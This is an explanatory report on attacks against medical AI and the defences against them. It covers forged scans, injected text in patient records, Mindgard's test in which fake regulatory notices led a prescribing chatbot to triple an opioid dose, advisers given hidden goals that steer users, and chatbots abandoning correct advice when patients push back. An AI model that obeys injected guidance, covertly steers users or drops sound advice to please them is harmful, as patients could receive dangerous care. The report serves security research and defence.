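After the researchers revealed that some images were synthetic, the radiologists told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Guessing would give about 50%, because half of the study's images were real. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 70% on a second set, which contained chest X-rays made by RoentGen, a specialised image generator from Stanford. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better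 than other radiologists. Tordjman says that the fakes often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines.

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists diagnosed fake and real X-rays about equally well, with around 92% accuracy. Skill at reading images therefore doesn't protect against a fake, because a radiologist who correctly reads a fake fracture still diagnoses a fracture that the patient doesn't have.

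An accuracy of 75% is also far too low for routine screening, because real hospitals would see very few fakes. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 is fake, and a radiologist judges 75% of each kind correctly. A radiologist who checked all 10,000 would probably catch the fake, but would also flag about 2,500 genuine images, which is more than any department could investigate.

Human review helps more when the radiologist knows something about the patient. Zhou and colleagues note that previous scans and clinical notes can reveal when someone has replaced an entire image, because the anatomy or medical history won't match. Mirsky and colleagues' altered scans are harder to catch this way because they keep the patient's own anatomy. Symptoms that don't fit a clear scan may still lead a doctor to order another test. If someone changed the file, a digital signature from the scanner could reveal the change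 even if no one can see it in the image.

### When a patient uses a chatbot alone

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home usually lacks the medical knowledge that helped the physicians in Xu's study resist wrong answers. In that study, written explanations made the AI's answers more convincing whether or not they were correct. They improved the public's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest gain and the largest loss the researchers saw.

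Even when nobody has tampered with a chatbot, people struggle to use it for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations written by doctors, name the conditions that might be responsible, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

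When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

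Part of the problem was that participants left out important symptoms. They also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they had filtered out very few of the wrong suggestions. The models are old now, and better ones may make fewer mistakes or ask more useful questions. But these results give little reason to expect patients to reject a wrong suggestion inserted by an attacker.

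An experiment outside medicine suggests that deliberate steering would go unnoticed too. Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden goal to promote a worse option, and 233 people consulted them about everyday choices, including which weight-loss medication to take. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option about five- to eightfold. In the scenarios about products and money, 86.8% of participants called one version of the misaligned adviser helpful and 78.9% said the same of the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

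Questioning a chatbot is an unreliable way for a doubtful patient to correct it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with altered messages, the chatbots kept most of their unsafe recommendations when asked about safety. Stronger resistance from the patient can even make good advice worse. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes how British researchers simulated 700 conversations with five free chatbots about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The chatbots always kept their correct advice to see a doctor when the simulated patient accepted it, but did so in only 225 of 350 conversations (64%) when the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. For a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel, they recommended a proper assessment in only 32% of conversations.

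An attacker might therefore add a few words that make symptoms sound trivial and have a similar effect to inventing a trial or a disease. However, the researchers tested openly reluctant patients, not altered messages.

The possible harm also depends on whether the patient needs anyone else's help to follow the advice. A patient told by a chatbot to take thalidomide would normally need a prescription, so a doctor or pharmacist could still refuse. But patients can buy a supplement or ignore chest pain without anyone's approval. False advice may still cause trouble if the patient later sees a doctor. Xu's study led Columbia researchers to describe a "persuasively misinformed patient", whose doctor has to work out what is wrong and also persuade the patient to give up an answer they already believe.

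## Who could carry out such an attack, and has it happened?

An attacker needs a motive to manipulate a medical AI and access to its inputs or training data. Many of the people with the easiest access are health care workers, suppliers or patients, and some of them could profit from a wrong output.

| Possible attacker | Access | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a hospital or software company | Records, images, training data or a model's standing instructions | A grudge, a bribe or a mistake to hide |
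| Criminal inside a hospital network | Whatever a stolen account can open | Ransom or blackmail |
| Company selling a drug or supplement | Paid influence over software, or web pages that models read | Sales |
| Doctor, clinic or insurer | The scans, notes and billing codes they handle | Higher income or lower costs |
| Patient | Their own messages, answers and documents | A prescription, a payment or time off work |
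| Hostile state | Possibly a supplier that serves many hospitals | Disruption, or harm to a chosen person |

Criminals are the best documented of these possible attackers. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, the highest number for any critical infrastructure sector. These criminals make money by locking systems or stealing data. Secretly altering a scan would earn them nothing unless they told the hospital, for example by threatening not to reveal which scans were false.

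*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might manipulate a medical model to advance their own interests. These organizations may not have to break into a system to do so.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has attacked a diagnostic AI, so the concern about hostile states rests on what they could do. Mirsky and colleagues, who forged the lung scans, suggested that someone might use such a forgery to stop a political candidate or commit an act of terrorism. A state might also have the patience to tamper with a supplier's training data. Abtahi warns that one compromised supplier could put dozens to hundreds of institutions at risk.

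### Money as a motive

Finlayson and colleagues based their 2018 argument on fraud, citing an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often pay according to the codes a hospital or doctor enters for each diagnosis and treatment. Some hospitals and doctors choose whichever codes pay most, a practice known as upcoding, and insurers use software to catch them. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to go further and require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who supplied an image to the algorithm would then have a financial reason to alter it.

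One hypothetical attack is based on the real case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required an AI to confirm from a photograph that each operation was needed, the dermatologist could have altered the photographs so that the AI always approved surgery, and healthy patients would still have been operated on. By altering photographs only in borderline cases, where experts often disagree, the dermatologist could have made the fraud nearly impossible for a human reviewer to detect.

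Submitting a photograph of somebody else's melanoma would be simpler than making an adversarial example, but easier to detect. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be almost as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or detect that a clinic had used the same image twice. An adversarial example keeps the patient's own features, so it would pass both checks.

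Insurers could cheat in the other direction. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever an AI confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified. A drug company could likewise alter scans in a clinical trial if regulators let an AI measure whether tumours had shrunk. One study that Finlayson and colleagues cite put the median revenue of a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion within four years of approval. A false result in such a trial could lead doctors to prescribe an ineffective drug to many patients.

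All of these scenarios are hypothetical, and most depend on insurers or regulators treating a model's output as decisive. The abstract of Finlayson's 2019 *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, again stresses competing interests and the billions of dollars at stake. AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* reports that, according to the article, nobody had yet found sophisticated attacks on healthcare AI, but upcoding was extremely common.

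The later article also dealt much less with images. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) says the 2018 paper concentrated on them partly because most of the prominent research at the time was in computer vision, and the paper was meant to interest security researchers in health care. The argument about money applies at least as well to text and billing codes. A clinic could submit a combination of codes that are each truthful but together trigger an unusually high payment. This requires no gradient calculations, so a fraudster would probably try it before learning to alter pixels.

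### Would an attacker choose such a complicated method?

Someone who can already change a hospital's records has simpler ways to hurt patients than misleading an AI. They could delete an allergy from a patient's chart or swap two people's test results. They could also shut the system down, as criminals often do. *Healthcare in Europe* reports that ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care in the EU in 2024.

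Many laboratory attacks also give the attacker more access than a real attacker would have. Pal and colleagues' attack needed full access to the classifier, and in Barrit and colleagues' experiment the attacker's role included writing the assistant's standing instructions.

This objection is convincing about criminals who want a quick ransom, but it applies only to attackers who have to break in first. The dermatologist in Finlayson's example takes the photographs, and patients write their own messages and bring their own documents.

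False documents have also become easy to make. Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, asked three commercial models to change names, dates or diagnoses in templates of doctors' sick notes. Each model received 2,100 requests. Gemini 2.5 refused none, GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66.0%. Claude refused every request that came with an image of the note, but only 7.0% of those that gave the note as plain text.

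The researchers then asked 116 people to imagine they were teaching assistants checking students' sick notes. The participants accepted 64.1% of the altered notes. That figure overstates how convincing a typical fake would be, because the researchers showed only altered images with no visible mistakes. But the participants' answers imply that they accepted only about 56% of the unaltered notes, so they could not tell the two apart. They were not clinicians, and the study did not test how a medical AI would handle the notes. It is evidence, though, that a patient could produce a false document without entering a hospital's network.

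An outsider doesn't always need detailed knowledge of the model, because pixel changes that cause errors in one model often cause errors in others, and text can be injected without knowing the model's parameters.

Subtle changes are also harder to discover. Staff notice a locked system immediately, and a nurse may notice a missing allergy by asking the patient, but an invisibly altered image produces what looks like an ordinary software error. The radiologist may correct that error, however, so the attack can fail without anyone knowing it took place. Subtle manipulation therefore suits someone who wants to repeat a small gain many times, such as a fraudulent clinic or a seller, better than someone who wants to be sure of harming one patient.

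### How exposed are the images?

An attacker who wants to alter other people's scans still has to reach them. Mirsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that a search had found roughly 2,700 medical image servers exposed to the internet. That count is old, and an outsider may not be able to change the files on an exposed server, since it may require a password or let strangers read images but not replace them. More direct evidence comes from an authorised but covert exercise in which the researchers intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network.

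Other routes depend on people. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist interviewed by Healthcare in Europe, pointed to stolen passwords and to the discs and USB drives that carry scans between clinics. He was worried about theft and malicious software, but a disc or drive could also bring in an altered image.

### What counts as a realistic test?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested medical language models with changed or misleading input. They judged that 11 (33%) mimicked situations a clinician could plausibly meet in routine work, three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 used implausible tests.

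The review rated two-thirds of the studies implausible, but that rating reflects how closely the tests resemble ordinary use and is little evidence of whether an attacker could carry them out. A study counted as implausible if it relied mainly on an intention to deceive the model, and 15 of the 19 implausible studies failed for that reason. They included Clusmann and colleagues' instructions hidden in cancer images, Lee and colleagues' altered patient messages and Omar's invented blood tests. Under this rule, even an accurate reconstruction of a real attack would count as implausible, because attacks aren't part of routine clinical communication.

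The review's other findings give more support to the sceptics. Nearly all the studies tested a model's response to isolated prompts, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new information arrives. Experts took part in 19 studies, but only eight of those used plausible scenarios. Chang and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not yet good enough to predict how language models would behave in working clinical decision support. Their search ended in September 2025, so it missed Barrit and colleagues' experiment, in which physicians made a series of decisions with the AI.

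### The closest confirmed case

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone altering the input to a working diagnostic AI in order to harm a patient. In the closest documented case, a company corrupted its own clinical decision support for money.

Practice Fusion sold electronic health record software that showed doctors alerts as they worked. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

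MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* cites court documents showing that the system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. We can't tell from this figure how many prescriptions the alerts changed or how many patients were harmed. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 similar arrangements with drug companies, but the settlement did not determine whether the company was liable for those.

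The alerts appeared when a patient met criteria that someone had chosen, as the software's maker intended. Nobody had tampered with the software's input, so this was not adversarial manipulation. But the case shows that a seller was willing to pay to influence doctors through software they trusted to be unbiased. Anyone who inspects an alert's criteria can compare them with a medical guideline. A language model could make the influence harder to see, because a model steered by hidden instructions can give each doctor a different argument.

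### A security test of a prescribing chatbot

The best-known security test of a medical AI product already in use involved Doctronic, whose software handles prescription renewals in a pilot that Utah began in January 2026. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients select a medicine they have taken before and answer clinical questions, and the AI decides whether a refill is appropriate. It also reports concerns that patients with an addiction might manipulate the system to get drugs, although the service excludes commonly abused painkillers and ADHD medicines.

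That month the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Its researchers gave the chatbot fake regulatory announcements, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic", and accepted a false claim that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) explains that the chatbot had said its knowledge ended in June 2024. The researchers presented their false guidance as newer than that, so nothing the model had learned could rule it out.

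Mindgard told Doctronic about the problem on 23 January. Axios reports that an automated message two days later described it as resolved. Mindgard replied that the flaws were still there, and Doctronic's support system closed the case again.

Doctronic and the state both objected that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told MedCity News that the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It works from a fixed list of 190 medicines, with no controlled drugs, and separate software checks doses against clinical databases. If he is right, a user might persuade the chatbot to write that it will triple a dose, but that would not change the prescription. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

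Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, and Mindgard sells tools for finding such flaws. If Pavelle's description is accurate, the OxyContin result can't happen in Utah, because the limits on drugs and doses are set outside the model. People can still use the public chatbot for medical advice, though Mindgard changed the chatbot's answers only in Mindgard's own sessions. To harm another patient this way, an attacker would have to get the false guidance into that patient's conversation or into a summary that a clinician later relies on.

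Pavelle's safeguards also don't stop a patient from giving false answers about side effects to get a refill, a risk that has little to do with AI security. The same lie might deceive a human doctor, but a doctor who knows the patient has a better chance of noticing.

In the pilot's first phase, physicians employed by Doctronic reviewed every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. These figures cover ordinary use, so they don't measure how the system would respond to someone trying to deceive it.

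The state's medical licensing board asked officials in spring 2026 to halt the pilot, mainly because renewing a medicine can require a doctor to reassess side effects and interactions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to refills without a doctor's review. That change would remove one human check that could catch a successful manipulation.

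Public lists of AI incidents can make tests like Mindgard's hard to tell from real attacks. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). That article describes Lee and colleagues' laboratory experiment, in which the patients were simulated and nobody took thalidomide. Anyone who counted the database's medical reports as attacks would wrongly include this experiment.

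### Why the lack of reports proves little

A lack of reports is strong evidence that no attack has happened only if someone would probably have noticed and reported one. Suppose each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would stay hidden is about 60% for ten attacks (0.95^10) and 0.6% for 100. The 5% is invented, but the calculation suggests that a lack of reports is better evidence against a large campaign than against a handful of attacks. If the real chance is much lower, even a large campaign could stay hidden.

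Detection is probably rare. ECRI (2026), the patient safety organisation, pointed out in August that health care has no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whom hospitals rely on to know about such errors. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure whether they had.

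In the same survey, 9% (about 11 people) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The published results don't separate accidents from manipulation, and nothing in them suggests that an attacker caused any of these errors. The sample is too small to estimate how common AI errors are across hospitals.

Information about attacks on imaging is no better. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but nobody can check this claim without such data.

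Abtahi argues that US and European patient privacy rules can make poisoned data even harder to detect, which an attacker can exploit. Finding it may require comparing records from many patients or several hospitals, which these rules restrict.

ECRI has since expanded its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service started in 1972, to cover suspected AI errors. Its staff investigate each report and share their findings with the sender. The network depends on somebody suspecting that an output was wrong. Investigators would probably also need the exact image or text that the AI read, to check whether anyone had altered it.

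## Which defences work, and how well?

Hospitals may never find out about an attack, so they need defences that work before anyone suspects a problem. Most published defences do well in tests designed by their own inventors, but many studies leave out a harder test, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. A defence also has to preserve accuracy on untouched scans and records, because the great majority of patients are not being attacked.

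### Training on altered images

Adversarial training is the most common way to protect a model against tiny changes to pixels. The developer attacks the model again and again during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, write the objective as:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_s \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta(s)} L(\theta, s+\delta) \right]$$

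Here $s$ is an input (an image and a question about it), $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $\Delta(s)$ is the set of changes available to the attacker. The inner part finds the change that causes the largest loss, $L$, for the current parameters, $\theta$. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the training inputs ($\mathbb{E}_s$). Ordinary training has only the outer part and uses unaltered images.

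Nobody can search through every possible change, so developers approximate the most damaging one with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. This makes training take much more computation. If the attack takes 10 steps, it adds roughly 10 passes through the network to each round of training.

Pramana and colleagues applied this training to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, using about 71,000 questions about eight kinds of medical image. They tested it on another 17,662. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and of the versions that reason before answering.

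| Version of the model | Untouched images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no medical fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Hardening lowered the model's normal accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and raised its accuracy under attack by 59 points. The first two rows show that standard fine-tuning made this model much more accurate on untouched images but also much easier to attack, which is a risk for hospitals that adapt a general model to their own images.

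The researchers tested the model against projected gradient descent, the same kind of attack it had trained against. They did not test other image attacks, altered text, or attacks on the model's reasoning.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) used a different attack for testing, one that searches for the smallest change that works. The model in this study scores how visible faint cylinders are in scans of a plastic block, which helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. It doesn't diagnose patients. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate on this scoring task from 52.3% to 7.3%. When the training also covered the model's second task, locating the cylinder, the rate was 12.5%. Neither version did significantly worse than the original on untouched scans.

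The protection was weaker against larger changes. One-step attacks almost never succeeded when they changed each pixel by up to about 1% of the brightness range, but about 60% succeeded when the limit was 10%. Balli and colleagues also found that retraining on adversarial images prepared in advance brought no improvement. The model became more resistant only when the software made new ones throughout training.

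In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Across five medical image collections, accuracy under attack was almost 0% for models without adversarial training and 57% to 74% for models with it. But the adversarially trained models were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For tissue slides, accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08%.

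The same study helps explain the loss. The researchers altered training images so that a model misread each one as a randomly chosen diagnosis, then relabelled the images to match. To a radiologist, the result would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A second model trained only on these images still identified pneumonia on untouched X-rays with 81.62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns that attackers exploit must therefore contain real information about disease, some of which a model loses when it learns to ignore them.

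Adversarial training can also make a model more accurate on poor-quality images. In one study that degraded retinal scans with blur, noise and similar faults, the adversarially trained model was right 60.90% of the time, compared with 27.72% for the ordinary model. A hospital with old or varied scanners might therefore gain more from adversarial training than it loses. The images were only 32 pixels wide, though, so the size of the trade-off on full-resolution scans is uncertain.

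In all three studies the attacker had full access to the hardened model, so the results don't depend on keeping the defence secret. The results apply only to small pixel changes. This kind of adversarial training does not address a forged tumour, instructions written in an image or a backdoor.

### Guarantees for very small changes

A model that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee instead, that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The usual method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, and takes the answer that the model gives most often. As *RRISE* (2026) explains, the guarantee then covers any change up to this radius:

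$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. The software uses a cautious estimate of $p_A$ based on the copies it has tried. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. The radius limits the total change to the image, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

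If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of copies get the answer "abnormal", the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. An attacker who spreads a total change of 0.32 evenly over a film of 224 by 224 pixels can move each pixel by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The attack in the earlier worked example moved every pixel by two steps, a total change of 1.76. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, the radius at this noise level would reach only about 0.95. More noise extends the radius but eventually hides the disease.

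The guarantee from randomised smoothing holds whatever the attacker knows, but many attackers can hide larger changes than it covers. The guarantee is also slow to calculate. *RRISE* puts the calculation at more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 everyday photographs, or nearly two minutes each, using up to 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Pramana and colleagues included randomised smoothing in their design but reported no certified accuracy, and they describe the method as still needing too much computation for realistic medical workloads.

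These guarantees usually cover the diagnosis but not the model's confidence in it. An attacker could leave the label "abnormal" in place and lower the confidence score enough to move a scan down the queue. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this kind of damage by grouping predictions by confidence and calculating a limit on how far confidence and accuracy could differ in each group under a small attack. For vision transformers tested on images like those used to set the limits, the limits held in 90% to 99% of groups. For an older convolutional network tested on less similar images, they held in only 23% to 57%. The calculation relies on an estimate of how sharply confidence changes when each image is altered slightly, so it is weaker than a strict guarantee. The researchers call the work a first step.

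### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and is meant to flag suspicious images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, built one that needs no training. It adds a little random noise to an image and measures how far the model's score moves. The score barely changes on an untouched image, but on an altered one it tends to swing back towards the original diagnosis.

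Adding random noise would not work on the simple linear model described earlier, where noise barely changes any score. In a deep network, an altered image probably sits in a small region of inputs that the network gets wrong, and random noise is often enough to move it out.

The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using four kinds of attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images that changed the diagnosis and wrongly flagged 3.0% of untouched images. Including attacks that failed to change the diagnosis lowered the detection rate to 86.1% for one network on chest X-rays, although failed attacks are less dangerous. The detector needs little computing power, but the researchers expect it to work less well against patches.

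They also argue that an attacker would struggle to design a change that survives the noise, but did not test this. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on reusing detectors across networks, cites earlier research showing that attackers who take a detector into account can often bypass it, even if it had seemed reliable. The 94.8% is therefore best taken as the rate for attackers who don't know about the detector.

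Even if the detector performs as advertised, it has the same problem with false alarms as a radiologist screening for fake X-rays. Suppose an attacker alters 5 of a hospital's 10,000 scans, and the detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of untouched ones. It would flag about 100 untouched scans along with about 5 altered ones.

| Scans | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 altered | about 5 | fewer than 1 |
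| 9,995 untouched | about 100 | about 9,895 |

Staff get about 105 alerts, and about 5 of them are for altered scans. If each alert took 10 minutes to investigate, checking them all would take more than 17 hours. At the rates Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska measured, there would be about 305 alerts for the same 5 altered scans. Most hospitals probably have far fewer altered scans than this, perhaps none, so nearly every alert would be false.

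The detector is still useful if an alert sets off a second automatic check. For example, software could compare the flagged scan with the copy on the scanner and call a person only if the two differ.

### Signing scans

Software can use a digital signature to check whether an image file has changed, without examining what the image looks like. When a scanner creates an image, its software calculates a short fingerprint of the pixel data and encrypts it with a private key. The receiving software decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key, calculates a new one from the received image, and compares the two. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the fingerprints won't match.

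DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, already provides for digital signatures. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, describes a creator's signature that can verify that the pixels have not changed since the image was created. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also describes a signature for the technician or physician who approves an image, which verifies that the pixels are the ones that person saw.

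Digital signatures work against both invisible changes and forged tumours, provided the scan is signed before it is altered. They don't affect the AI's accuracy. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the system works can't sign an altered scan without the private key, so signing avoids the main weakness of detectors, but the hospital has to protect the keys.

The signature has to be checked just before the AI reads the image, since a check on arrival at the PACS would miss any later change. The original signature also stops matching if ordinary processing along the way shrinks the image or compresses it with some loss of detail. Signatures don't record how an image was processed, which *Medical Image Data Provenance for Medical Cyber-Physical System* (2024) lists as a limitation, along with the work of managing keys. Each program that changes the image would have to check the old signature,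 record what it did and sign the result.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture is accurate, because it can't reveal an adversarial patch on the camera's lens. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), on checking images submitted to medical collections, similarly distinguishes an intact file from a real examination. The paper proposes a registry that records an image's origin as unknown if nobody has verified that origin, even when the image passes every visual test.

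The bigger obstacle is that few hospitals could use digital signatures today. The 2024 edition of the DICOM standard makes the creator's signature optional, and according to Diagnostic Imaging, manufacturers have not implemented most of DICOM's security features. *DICOM Part 15 Security and Medical Device Software*, by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, notes that some major equipment still lacked these features in 2022. As long as most genuine scans are unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering. An AI that accepted only signed scans would reject many genuine ones, including those on discs from outside clinics.

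### Filters and warnings for text

The simplest defence for language models is to add a warning to the model's instructions, like Omar's one-line caution. Another common defence is a filter that checks for injected text before the model processes it.

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) compared seven existing defences on 591 patient cases from the MedQA exam questions. The researchers added to each case one passage arguing for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model instructions and six were meant to persuade it.

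They tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, each working alone and in multi-agent systems, where several copies of a model act as different clinicians and discuss the case. MDAgents assigns one clinician or a team, depending on how complex the case is. In MedAgents, specialists talk until they agree. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer.

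| Defence | Qwen alone | Qwen in MDAgents | Qwen in MedAgents | Llama alone | Llama in MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the instructions | 20.1% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

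The warning helped Qwen but made almost no difference to Llama. The filters did better, mainly by stopping passages that contained instructions. PromptArmor removes the text it flags, so the system can still answer, whereas the clinician gets no answer if PromptGuard 2 flags a record. PromptArmor flagged nothing on two other benchmarks that relied on persuasion. This fits the limited success of the simple defences built into one of them, MPIB.

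Training a model to resist attacks can be a worse defence than a filter. Sakib and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In MDAgents, attacks still succeeded 54.7% of the time, and accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

### Why discussion didn't help

A team of agents can be safer than one model when the agents make different mistakes, because the others can outvote an agent that is wrong. In these systems, all the agents read the same record, so the same passage misled many of them at once. When Llama worked in MDAgents teams, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five untouched records. With the attacker's passage added, they did so in almost two-thirds, and the answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted.

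MedAgents reduced the attack success rate somewhat, but using MDAgents with Llama raised it from 52.2% to 60.9%. The number of agents matters less than whether at least one has evidence the attacker could not reach.

### Checking advice against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues found that the models often identified false text when asked about it separately. After an attack had succeeded, the researchers asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the added passage. It rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time.

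They used this result to build a defence based on the way doctors write notes. A small model first sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any judgement supports the answer the system has already given. If none does, the answer stands. Otherwise, a third step compares each judgement with the findings and with general medical knowledge. The software deletes the judgements that fail this check, and the system answers again.

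In one case, the system correctly recommended the preventive drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After an attacker added a note, it recommended reassurance and follow-up instead. The defence deleted the note, which the findings did not support, but kept a genuine statement that the mother's detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. The system then recommended zidovudine again.

Sorting the sentences first prevents false text from serving as evidence for itself. Without that step, one kind of attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. Most of the remaining failures came from the comparison with the findings, which rejected the attacker's text 87% of the time.

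The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records and lowered accuracy on untouched cases by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The loss of accuracy would probably be larger in a hospital, where records contain a lot of good advice from colleagues. Adding a correct expert note to each MedQA case raised the accuracy of Qwen in MDAgents from 89% to 98%. With the defence running, accuracy was 93%, because the software had deleted some of the correct notes. On a much harder set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. The software tends to delete advice that the model lacks the information to confirm, and a clinician would most want an expert's opinion in those cases.

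Unlike many researchers, Sakib and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. Three attacks designed to defeat its separate steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. These tests used 100 questions and one model, Qwen. They suggest that the defence helps against informed attackers, but that a persistent one would still succeed about a third of the time.

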